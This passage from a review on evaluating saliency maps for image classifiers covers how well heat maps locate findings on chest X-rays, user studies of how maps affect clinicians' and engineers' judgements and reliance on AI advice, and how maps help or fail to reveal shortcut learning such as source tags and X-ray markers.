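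The model's confidence was a better guide than its heat maps to which flags were false. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, where the model was trained, selecting by the maps slightly raised the share of false flags.

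### Showing a clinician where a finding lies

A heat map can point doctors to a finding without explaining the model. If that is all a hospital wants, the map only has to mark the right place often enough. Overlap and hit rate measure this directly, provided the hospital tests its own X-rays and reports each finding separately. The peak of the DenseNet's map hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH and 5.3% of pleural thickenings (a thickened lining around the lung) in Hanoi. An overall average would hide the fact that the maps worked best for the heart, which radiologists can find without help. The hospital should also score an average outline, since a map that cannot beat it adds nothing about the individual patient.

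Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or outlining model to locate findings. Such a model learns from experts' markings, whereas a classifier learns only whether a finding is present, so its training doesn't require it to respond to the whole finding or stop at its edges. Their U-Net and RetinaNet did significantly better than every saliency method. The comparison was uneven because only these two networks were trained on outlines or boxes, but a hospital choosing a product has no reason to correct for that. *PatchCLIP enables region specific contrastive health record and image joint training* likewise rates specialised abnormality detectors above general vision-language models.

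*CLARiTy* (2025) describes a transformer that locates chest findings without Grad-CAM. Its accuracy dropped most when the researchers removed the component that produces its location maps, and especially the training signal that compares those maps with masks. Training a model on where radiologists look may not be enough to make its heat maps match their attention. When *CheXthought* (2026) added radiologists' points of attention to a model's training, the average correlation between its Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' attention fell from 0.083 to −0.004 on 300 new X-rays.

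The drawback is that radiologists have to draw outlines on thousands of images, and the result can still be mediocre, as the U-Net's score of 0.404 shows. But a doctor can correct an outline, and Innani and colleagues count outlines among the outputs that a pathologist can inspect without any added explanation. If the hospital keeps a separate classifier for the diagnosis, the outline shows where the outlining model found disease, which may not be what led the classifier to flag the image.

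## How heat maps affect the people who see them

A heat map that marks exactly the right place helps only if people read it correctly and change a decision because of it. Experiments measure this by comparing how people do a task with and without the maps. The group without maps should still see everything else, including the model's prediction. Otherwise a gain may come from the prediction rather than the map.

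### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. They trained a VGG-16 network to detect objects such as cats and horses, and chose 14 new photographs. Participants predicted whether the network would detect the animal in each one, and earned £0.50 for every correct answer.

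Before each new photograph, participants studied 12 similar ones along with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, because the map could have hinted at the answer.

Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. Over 14 photographs, that is 8.5 correct answers instead of 7.7, a barely significant difference statistically. Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, because the photographs included none in which the network correctly reported nothing.

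Participants overestimated the network's accuracy. Across all groups, they expected it to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right 42.9% of the time. Even those who saw heat maps predicted fewer than half of its errors (43.8% of the missed animals and 49.2% of the false alarms).

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned the background or colours. The maps' focus on the animal helps if the network relies on ears and legs. But a heat map can't highlight the brightness or contrast of a whole photograph, because these properties have no specific location, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that the maps may draw attention away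 from them. Maps of the missed animals were also nearly useless, because there was little evidence to display.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience for tasks closer to an engineer's work. In the first task, participants judged which of two networks was more likely to be right about a photograph. Both networks were meant to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains. In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring about a third of a photograph would change a network's answer.

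All participants first studied 32 examples. Some saw maps only during this training, and others also saw them during the test. Im and colleagues used SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, as well as artificial "oracle" maps that they drew using simple rules and that pointed towards the answer. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always revealed the answer.

| Map | When people saw it | Correct choice of network | Correct prediction about blur |
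|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | Training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no row differed significantly from the first. This is only weak evidence that maps have no effect, because each group had about six people and the margins of error were around ten percentage points. The two SmoothGrad results for choosing a network show how uncertain the figures are, since one suggests a large benefit and the other a large harm.

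Even with the oracle map, which contained the answer, people chose the wrong network about a quarter of the time, and their accounts of what the highlighting meant varied widely. A perfectly faithful map would have the same problem, because viewers would still have to work out for themselves what it means.

The maps may also have distracted people from a simple pattern. When the network had not detected a bus or train in the original photograph, blurring never changed its answer. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. One person who had seen Grad-CAM maps wrote, "It looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". In the first task, the oracle maps helped people describe the networks. Five of the 12 people who saw them mentioned that one network reacted to cars, compared with one of the six without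 maps, but they did not make significantly better choices.

### Judging whether the model is right

Ecologists and doctors more often have to decide whether to accept a model's output than to predict it. Two earlier studies, by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) and by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022, the HIVE framework), asked people to judge a model's predictions with the help of maps. According to Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, both studies found that how well a map located the object did not indicate how well people could judge the prediction with it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the method with the best overlap scores is the one that best helps doctors catch errors.

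In HIVE, people with Grad-CAM maps did better than chance. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) cites HIVE among the studies showing that explanations can lead people to trust a model when they should not. These findings are compatible, because people can beat chance and still accept many wrong outputs.

Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of map directly. They randomly assigned graduates in information and communication technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, and analysed the answers of 166. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet-50 would classify correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs it would get right. The researchers also scored the maps on seven mathematical metrics, three of which appear here:

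| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of the map's score inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Kares and colleagues preregistered the prediction that guided backpropagation would be the most useful method. It did best on four of the seven metrics, but people estimated the network's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with guided backpropagation or LIME. For single photographs, only Grad-CAM's lead over LIME was significant. Guided backpropagation's maps barely change when a network's weights are scrambled, so people may have learned less about this network from them.

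The differences between the methods are small, and the study had no group without maps, so it cannot show that Grad-CAM helped. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have made fewer mistakes than any of the three groups.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes with better metric scores. With guided backpropagation and LIME, people made better estimates for classes with better deletion scores. With Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, they did so for classes with a larger share of the score inside the box. For other metrics, the relationship was sometimes reversed. With LIME, for instance, people made worse estimates for classes with better insertion scores. Each comparison used only 12 classes, so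 a few unusual classes could have produced either kind of result.

Earlier studies that Kares and colleagues review also had mixed results. Morrison and colleagues found that Grad-CAM outperformed LIME in a game-based experiment. Colin and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on three classifiers and found that it helped people predict the output of only one.

### When the advice is wrong

Even experienced doctors can accept a model's wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

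| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists saw suggestions without heat maps. A heat map would be valuable if it helped them notice when a suggestion was wrong, and a trial in Milan suggests that it can.

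AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a trial led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammography exams three times, at least a month apart: first without help, then with a model's advice, and finally with both the advice and Grad-CAM maps. Without telling them, the researchers shifted the advice by one BI-RADS category in 30% of the exams. The radiologists saw some of this altered advice before forming an opinion and some afterwards, when they could still revise their reading.

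| | Advice alone | Advice with Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed altered advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct reading to match altered advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The maps seem to have halved both kinds of error. The least experienced radiologists improved most, with their error rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. The most experienced still made errors in about one in six altered cases. On exams with unaltered advice, accuracy was 86.2% without help and 90.1% with advice and maps, although the advice could account for some or all of that gain.

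This is the most encouraging result here for heat maps in medicine, but the study's design could exaggerate it. All six radiologists used the maps last, after they had read the exams twice and had more practice with the model. A trial that varied the order could separate the effect of the maps from that of experience.

Altering the advice may also have made the maps more useful for spotting errors than they usually are. If the researchers left the maps unchanged, each one still explained the model's original output, and a radiologist could have noticed that it did not fit the altered grade. When a model makes its own mistake, Grad-CAM explains the mistaken output, so the map may fit the wrong advice.

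### When the advice is right

Doctors also make errors by rejecting good advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, with 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries. Each participant looked for bleeding in the same 50 head CT cases in three sessions, in random order: one without AI, one with an AI prediction, and one with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

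Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. The annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports from the *Lancet Digital Health* version of the study that when participants had correct advice with annotations, their odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 88% of the time. Correct advice with annotations did not make participants significantly faster.

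The 1.84 figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and predictions can improve accuracy on their own. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7 before they saw any explanations. The 1.84 figure also covers only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made doctors more willing to agree with it would have helped.

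The finding that rejecting good advice does more harm than following bad advice depends partly on how often the advice is good. In the brain-scan trial, it was correct in 40 of the 50 cases, or 80% of the time. Suppose a doctor wrongly rejects 10% of the correct advice and wrongly follows 30% of the incorrect advice. The doctor would then make four errors by rejecting correct advice and three by following incorrect advice, even though each piece of incorrect advice is three times as likely to cause an error. With a less accurate model, the balance would reverse. Still, *Calibrating Reliance* found a similar pattern among over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI scans and spinal X-rays. It concludes that ignoring the AI was both more common and more harmful than relying on it too much.

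The annotations in the brain-scan trial may also have marked suspected bleeding rather than the areas that influenced the model. If so, the trial is evidence for showing doctors where to look, but not for saliency maps in particular.

Doctors who do not specialise in imaging may have the most to gain. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that correct advice helped these doctors. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* says that AI advice software could particularly help internal medicine and emergency doctors, but that the researchers wanted to know how to present the advice without encouraging "blind over-reliance" when it is wrong.

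*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports another positive result, from a test in which six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus up to 12 boxes around the image patches that contributed most to it. The network calculates evidence for each patch and builds its prediction from that evidence, so the boxes show part of the calculation. The researchers warned participants that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, a sensible precaution that a deployed product could copy. Three of the six ophthalmologists also co-wrote the paper, so they may have understood the boxes better than an ordinary user would.

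### What users ask for

People who use a vision model outside work seem to want help with their task more than an explanation of the model. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The users ranged from beginners to bird experts, and from people who did not know the app used AI to people who built AI systems. Each saw mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: a heat map, similar example images, scores for named concepts, and "prototypes" that match parts of the bird to parts of training images.

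All 20 participants wanted practical information that would help them work with the bird-identification app. They hoped to learn when to trust an identification, how to take a better photograph and how to recognise the bird themselves. Some also wanted to give the developers better feedback. They preferred explanations based on concepts and prototypes, which explain an identification by the bird's parts, much as a person would.

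According to Panigrahi and colleagues, people often struggle to tell what a heat map has highlighted. In Kim and colleagues' study of the bird identification app Merlin, users also wanted to know why the highlighted regions were important. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they showed users mock-ups that didn't describe how the app identified a bird. The mock-ups can therefore only show what kinds of explanation people like.

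Panigrahi and colleagues tried to make heat maps and two other kinds of explanation easier to use by letting people interact with them. Their 24 participants, again with varied knowledge of birds and machine learning, tried mock-ups with three types of control:

- A slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Labels appeared when the user pointed at a part of the bird.
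- Menus changed features such as the colour of a wing and updated the model's prediction and explanation.

Participants significantly preferred the labels to a static explanation and to the editing menus. Twelve said the slider made the explanations less overwhelming. Twelve found the menus overwhelming, partly because six menus with two options each allow 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Twenty found the edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning at a high level.

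Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions, and the study did not test whether they could predict its behaviour or catch its mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues also worry that a user might keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believed. With a real model, however, the editing menus would let the user see whether changing the wing changes the answer, which a static heat map cannot show.

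### Trust compared with accuracy

Heat maps often change people's trust in a model and their ability to judge it by different amounts. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, the maps slightly improved participants' predictions, but the typical participant was "slightly confident" with or without them. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of map and found that people performed better with Grad-CAM, but found no significant differences in satisfaction, trust in the maps or trust in the network. Each participant saw only one kind of map, so they could not tell that another would have taught them more. An engineer who chooses a method by asking users whether they like it could easily miss such a difference in performance.

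Explanations do not reliably increase trust. Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanations or random ones found a positive effect on trust.

Confidence can also change without the viewer learning anything new from the image. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed the grade because they noticed a finding they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

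Average accuracy can hide the same problem, because people who agree with a good model more often will be right more often even if they have become no better at judging it. For example, suppose the Glacier Bay detector reports 100 seals and 80 of them are real. Without heat maps, a park manager accepts three quarters of the detections, whether they are real or not. Persuasive maps raise this to 90%:

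| | Real seals accepted | False detections accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 of 100 |
| With persuasive maps | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 of 100 |

The manager makes nine more correct decisions but also accepts three more false detections. A study that reported only average accuracy would count the maps as a success, although random highlights would have produced the same result if they had made the manager more willing to accept the model's detections. To find out whether the maps help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, researchers have to report decisions about each separately, as the Milan trial did for wrong advice.

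*Calibrating Reliance* studied AI advice in general rather than heat maps. The advice raised average accuracy by two percentage points and confidence by three points on a standardised scale, but appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. This shows that accuracy and confidence can both improve modestly while inappropriate reliance remains common.

The same test would work for an ecologist who uses heat maps to defend a seal count to a manager. The maps are persuasive if a few good examples remove the manager's doubts. To check whether they are informative, the ecologist can mix in some of the detector's false alarms, with their maps, and see whether the manager rejects more false alarms than before without also rejecting more real seals.

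## Whether saliency maps reveal shortcuts

Saliency maps became popular for audits because they can reveal when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason. Researchers often use the name Clever Hans for a model that relies on a shortcut, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

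### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers trained on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on test pictures. One was a deep network, and its LRP maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The other used an older technique, and its maps centred on the lower left corner of some horse pictures, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed before.

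Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which significantly weakened the older classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits would be convincing even if LRP were unreliable, but without the maps the researchers might never have thought to try them.

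### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks using the approach of several published COVID-19 detectors. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and their negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

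To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

The researchers tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative X-ray's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%, and the positive X-ray's fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported *p*-values, only four patches raised the negative X-ray's score more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's score as much. The researchers also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray, where shoulders tended to appear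 in positive X-rays, and the log odds rose by 6.57.

These figures come from individual examples, but DeGrave and colleagues also found supporting evidence without using the saliency maps. They trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse, and the generators changed the letters and the image borders as well as the lungs.

In this case, the drop in accuracy had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped identify it. Testing a model at another hospital will not always reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their two datasets, so a model could use them and still do well on the new X-rays.

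The choice of map can also determine whether a possible shortcut is visible. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, which the paper treats only as possible shortcuts.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

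An engineer who inherits a model may not know which shortcuts to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In the training pictures of one class, they added a hospital tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or blurred the background.

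They checked whether each network relied on the signal by adding it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class linked with that signal. A normal network had to switch less than 10% of the time for every signal. This is the same kind of test as pasting the tag onto the Ferrari, and it doesn't require a saliency map.

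They then compared maps using structural similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They had three measures:

- Known-signal detection compares the map of a network that relies on the signal, for a picture containing it, with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
- Cause for concern compares that network's maps of clean pictures with a normal network's. A high score is bad, because the maps give no hint that anything is wrong.
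- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of pictures that contain the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal network looks as guilty as the other. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

The results for the hand X-rays were:

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
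| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm against the ideal map, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods found the tag moderately well when it was in the picture, and the results for the stripes were similar. They did badly with the blur, scoring at most 0.35 on any of the three tasks, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was. (An appendix table that seems to report the same comparison for hand X-rays gives much higher blur scores, from 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

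Shortcuts like blur also occur in real X-rays. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) show that networks can detect COVID-19 from an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings. Like brightness, these are properties of the whole image, so there is no particular region for a heat map to highlight.

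The false-alarm results weaken even the favorable findings about tags. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's match with the ideal map was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks that ignored it. Guided backpropagation, which was best at finding a known tag, also had the highest false-alarm scores for tags on the X-rays. A tag has sharp edges, and this method tends to highlight edges whatever the network has learned.

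The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. They are low for three of the methods, so the maps of clean pictures differed between the two kinds of network. But the maps of two normal networks can also differ a lot, as Arun and colleagues found with retrained networks, and the paper gives no score for such a pair. An engineer with a single model also has no normal network to compare it with. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. This is plausible when the tag isn't in the picture, but their study of users is better evidence for it than these scores.

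### Whether people reject the faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

Some people saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw only predictions. Others saw scores for how strongly the model responded to named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced an answer. The median ratings were:

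| | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The maps helped somewhat, since the faulty model's median rating was 3 with them, one point lower than with predictions alone. But 3 is a neutral rating, and a hospital would want its engineers to reject such a model outright. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected it. The concept scores have a similar limitation, because someone has to think of testing the tag as a concept.

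Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using maps to confirm a visible shortcut that the engineer already suspects. The engineer should compute the map on pictures that contain the suspected feature, for the class linked with that feature. Given the false alarms, it would be safer to also add or remove the feature and see whether the model's answer changes.

Nobody suspected the horse tag before seeing the maps, which seems to contradict this conclusion, but the tag was easy to notice because it was common and nowhere near the horse. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, ten randomly chosen pictures have an 89% chance of including at least one. If only one picture in a hundred has it, the chance falls to about 10%, and the engineer may look at ten maps and see nothing wrong.

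### Heat on an empty corner

Birchfield's network with the white square shows what can happen when the shortcut is missing from the picture. Birchfield compared it with a network of the same design that had never seen the marker, and recorded how often each map's peak fell inside the marker's 5 by 5 pixels:

| | Original network | Network trained with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean pictures | 86.5% | 63.0% |
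| Accuracy, marked pictures | 83.5% | 98.0% |
| Plain gradient peaks in corner, marked pictures | 0% | 96% |
| Grad-CAM peaks in corner, marked pictures | 0% | 100% |
| Plain gradient peaks in corner, clean pictures | Not reported | 56% |
| Grad-CAM peaks in corner, clean pictures | Not reported | 92% |

Both methods worked almost perfectly on marked pictures. This is the easy case, because the marker is bright and never moves, and the researcher knows where it is.

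Birchfield considers Grad-CAM the more trustworthy detector on clean pictures because its peak stayed in the corner more often. An engineer who didn't know about the marker would see a red spot on empty background and have to decide whether it was a warning or a fault in the map.

The accuracy figures suggest that the empty corner did matter. If the test set has equal numbers of cats and automobiles, and only automobiles carry the marker, an accuracy of 98.0% means that the network got at least 96% of the cats right. Since it scored only 63.0% on clean pictures, it must have got at most 30% of the unmarked automobiles right. It called most of them cats, presumably because it had learned to treat a corner without a white square as evidence for "cat".

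Lapuschkin and colleagues found a real network that had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by an empty border around the photograph. The network accepted only square images, so software padded the others, and the padding in aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

The heat in Birchfield's experiment could still be partly an artefact. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image. If training with the marker gave a large weight to a feature map that is always somewhat active in that corner, the corner would show heat whatever it contained. Birchfield describes the network as anchored to the spot regardless of what is there. The heat would then fairly warn of a problem with the network without explaining the particular prediction well.

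Two further results would help to settle this. The first is a breakdown of the Grad-CAM maps by the network's answer, which Birchfield does not report. Grad-CAM shows evidence for a class, so heat on an empty corner makes sense when the network answers "cat" but not when it answers "automobile". An engineer could get the second result by replacing the clean corner with background from other pictures and checking whether the score changes more than it does after the same edit elsewhere. Chance alone cannot explain the plain gradient's peaks in the clean corner, since the marker's area is only about 2.4% of a 32 by 32 picture.

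Grad-CAM does not always reveal shortcuts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that was trained with an artificial patch as a shortcut and then often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. In the paper's example, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. An engineer might conclude that the network confused the animals because they look similar, and collect more pictures of sheep, which might not help. The researchers found the cause by tracing the misclassification to the training pictures that influenced it, where the important pixels were in the patch.

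### How engineers look for shortcuts

Engineers may not look for a shortcut if the model seems accurate. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 practitioners how they would decide whether a room classifier for blind people was ready to use. The researchers had planted flaws, such as a television that appeared in every training picture of a living room and in no picture of any other room. Saliency maps were almost the only explanation tool the practitioners mentioned.

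Most participants started from the model's wrong answers. Three quarters of those with moderate or high experience in computer vision discussed looking for hidden flaws only when the interviewer prompted them. One said that once a model reaches 99.9% accuracy, "I don't look at the saliency maps anymore". Birchfield's faulty network scored 98.0% on marked pictures, so someone with this habit could easily approve such a model. Some participants also considered an irrelevant feature acceptable as long as the answers were right.

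Only three of the 18 tested their ideas about which features the model was using, for example by hiding a suspected one. Most of the others changed something and checked whether the model improved. They used saliency maps to look for bad features, to judge from the general shape of the highlights whether the model had learned anything sensible, and to check the model one last time before release. Most also used them to explain the model to clients and other stakeholders.

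Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 practitioners an hour with a faulty bird classifier (*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, 2022). Their tool combined SmoothGrad maps with searchable lists of the features that the maps highlighted across many pictures. Crowd workers had named these features. The classifier recognised Gila woodpeckers by the cactus that appeared in every training picture of them. Some of the test pictures had no cactus, so this shortcut caused visible errors. The classifier also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, but the water was in the test pictures too, so the answers were still correct.

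Participants found 3.5 problems on average, and the most successful found seven. They did not think of problems like the model's reliance on water unless the researchers prompted them, although some came across one while investigating an error. Five participants used the lists of features to review what the model had learned, and quickly noticed that "cactus" and "water" were odd features for recognising a bird.

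The maps also misled people. Some assumed that anything the map highlighted in a correctly classified picture was a proper feature. Others generalised from very few pictures and proposed the wrong fix. One participant decided that the model relied on colour for most species, found pictures that seemed to confirm it, and stopped looking for other problems. The study had no comparison group without maps, so it cannot show how many of the problems people would have found anyway.

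Published papers can make the same kind of mistake. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for the eight cancer cases and eight normal cases on which the model was most confident. The cancer maps centre on the prostate and pelvis, which the paper presents as evidence that the model has not learned a shortcut. But the model classified all sixteen scans correctly, and a shortcut might be easier to see in the uncertain and misclassified scans that were left out. The prostate is also near the middle of the image, where many maps would peak anyway.

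Innani and colleagues recommend that Grad-CAM users report which layer they used, scramble the weights, run removal tests and compare the maps with experts' markings. These checks would make the sixteen maps more credible. However, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that looking at individual heat maps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts.

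### Sorting thousands of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to examine a whole dataset. It computes a map for every picture of a class and groups the maps by similarity. If the groups are clearly separate, the model may be using several strategies, and a person looks at examples from each group to work out what those strategies are.

For the older horse classifier, SpRAy found four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag (one in upright pictures, the other in wide ones). SpRAy also found the aeroplane borders, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes themselves.

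*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies the method to brain scans. The researchers shrank the scans and their LRP maps, grouped them, and averaged the maps within each group. The shortcut comes from skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes the skull from the scan. Like the aeroplane borders, it came from preparing the images after they were recorded.

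Grouping works best when a shortcut always appears in the same place. The horse tag probably formed two groups because its position depended on the shape of the picture, and a tag that could appear anywhere might not form a clear group. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by dividing each picture into named parts, such as "sky" or "road", and adding up the scores for each part across the dataset. This needs software that can recognise the parts, and it may not be able to recognise a source tag.

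People still have to interpret the results, and every grouping method depends on how faithful its maps are. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that heat maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, but only after experts reviewed many maps. It describes software that edits chest X-rays instead, so researchers can see how a model responds when a finding changes. One risk of this approach is that image generators can add details that do not belong in the image.

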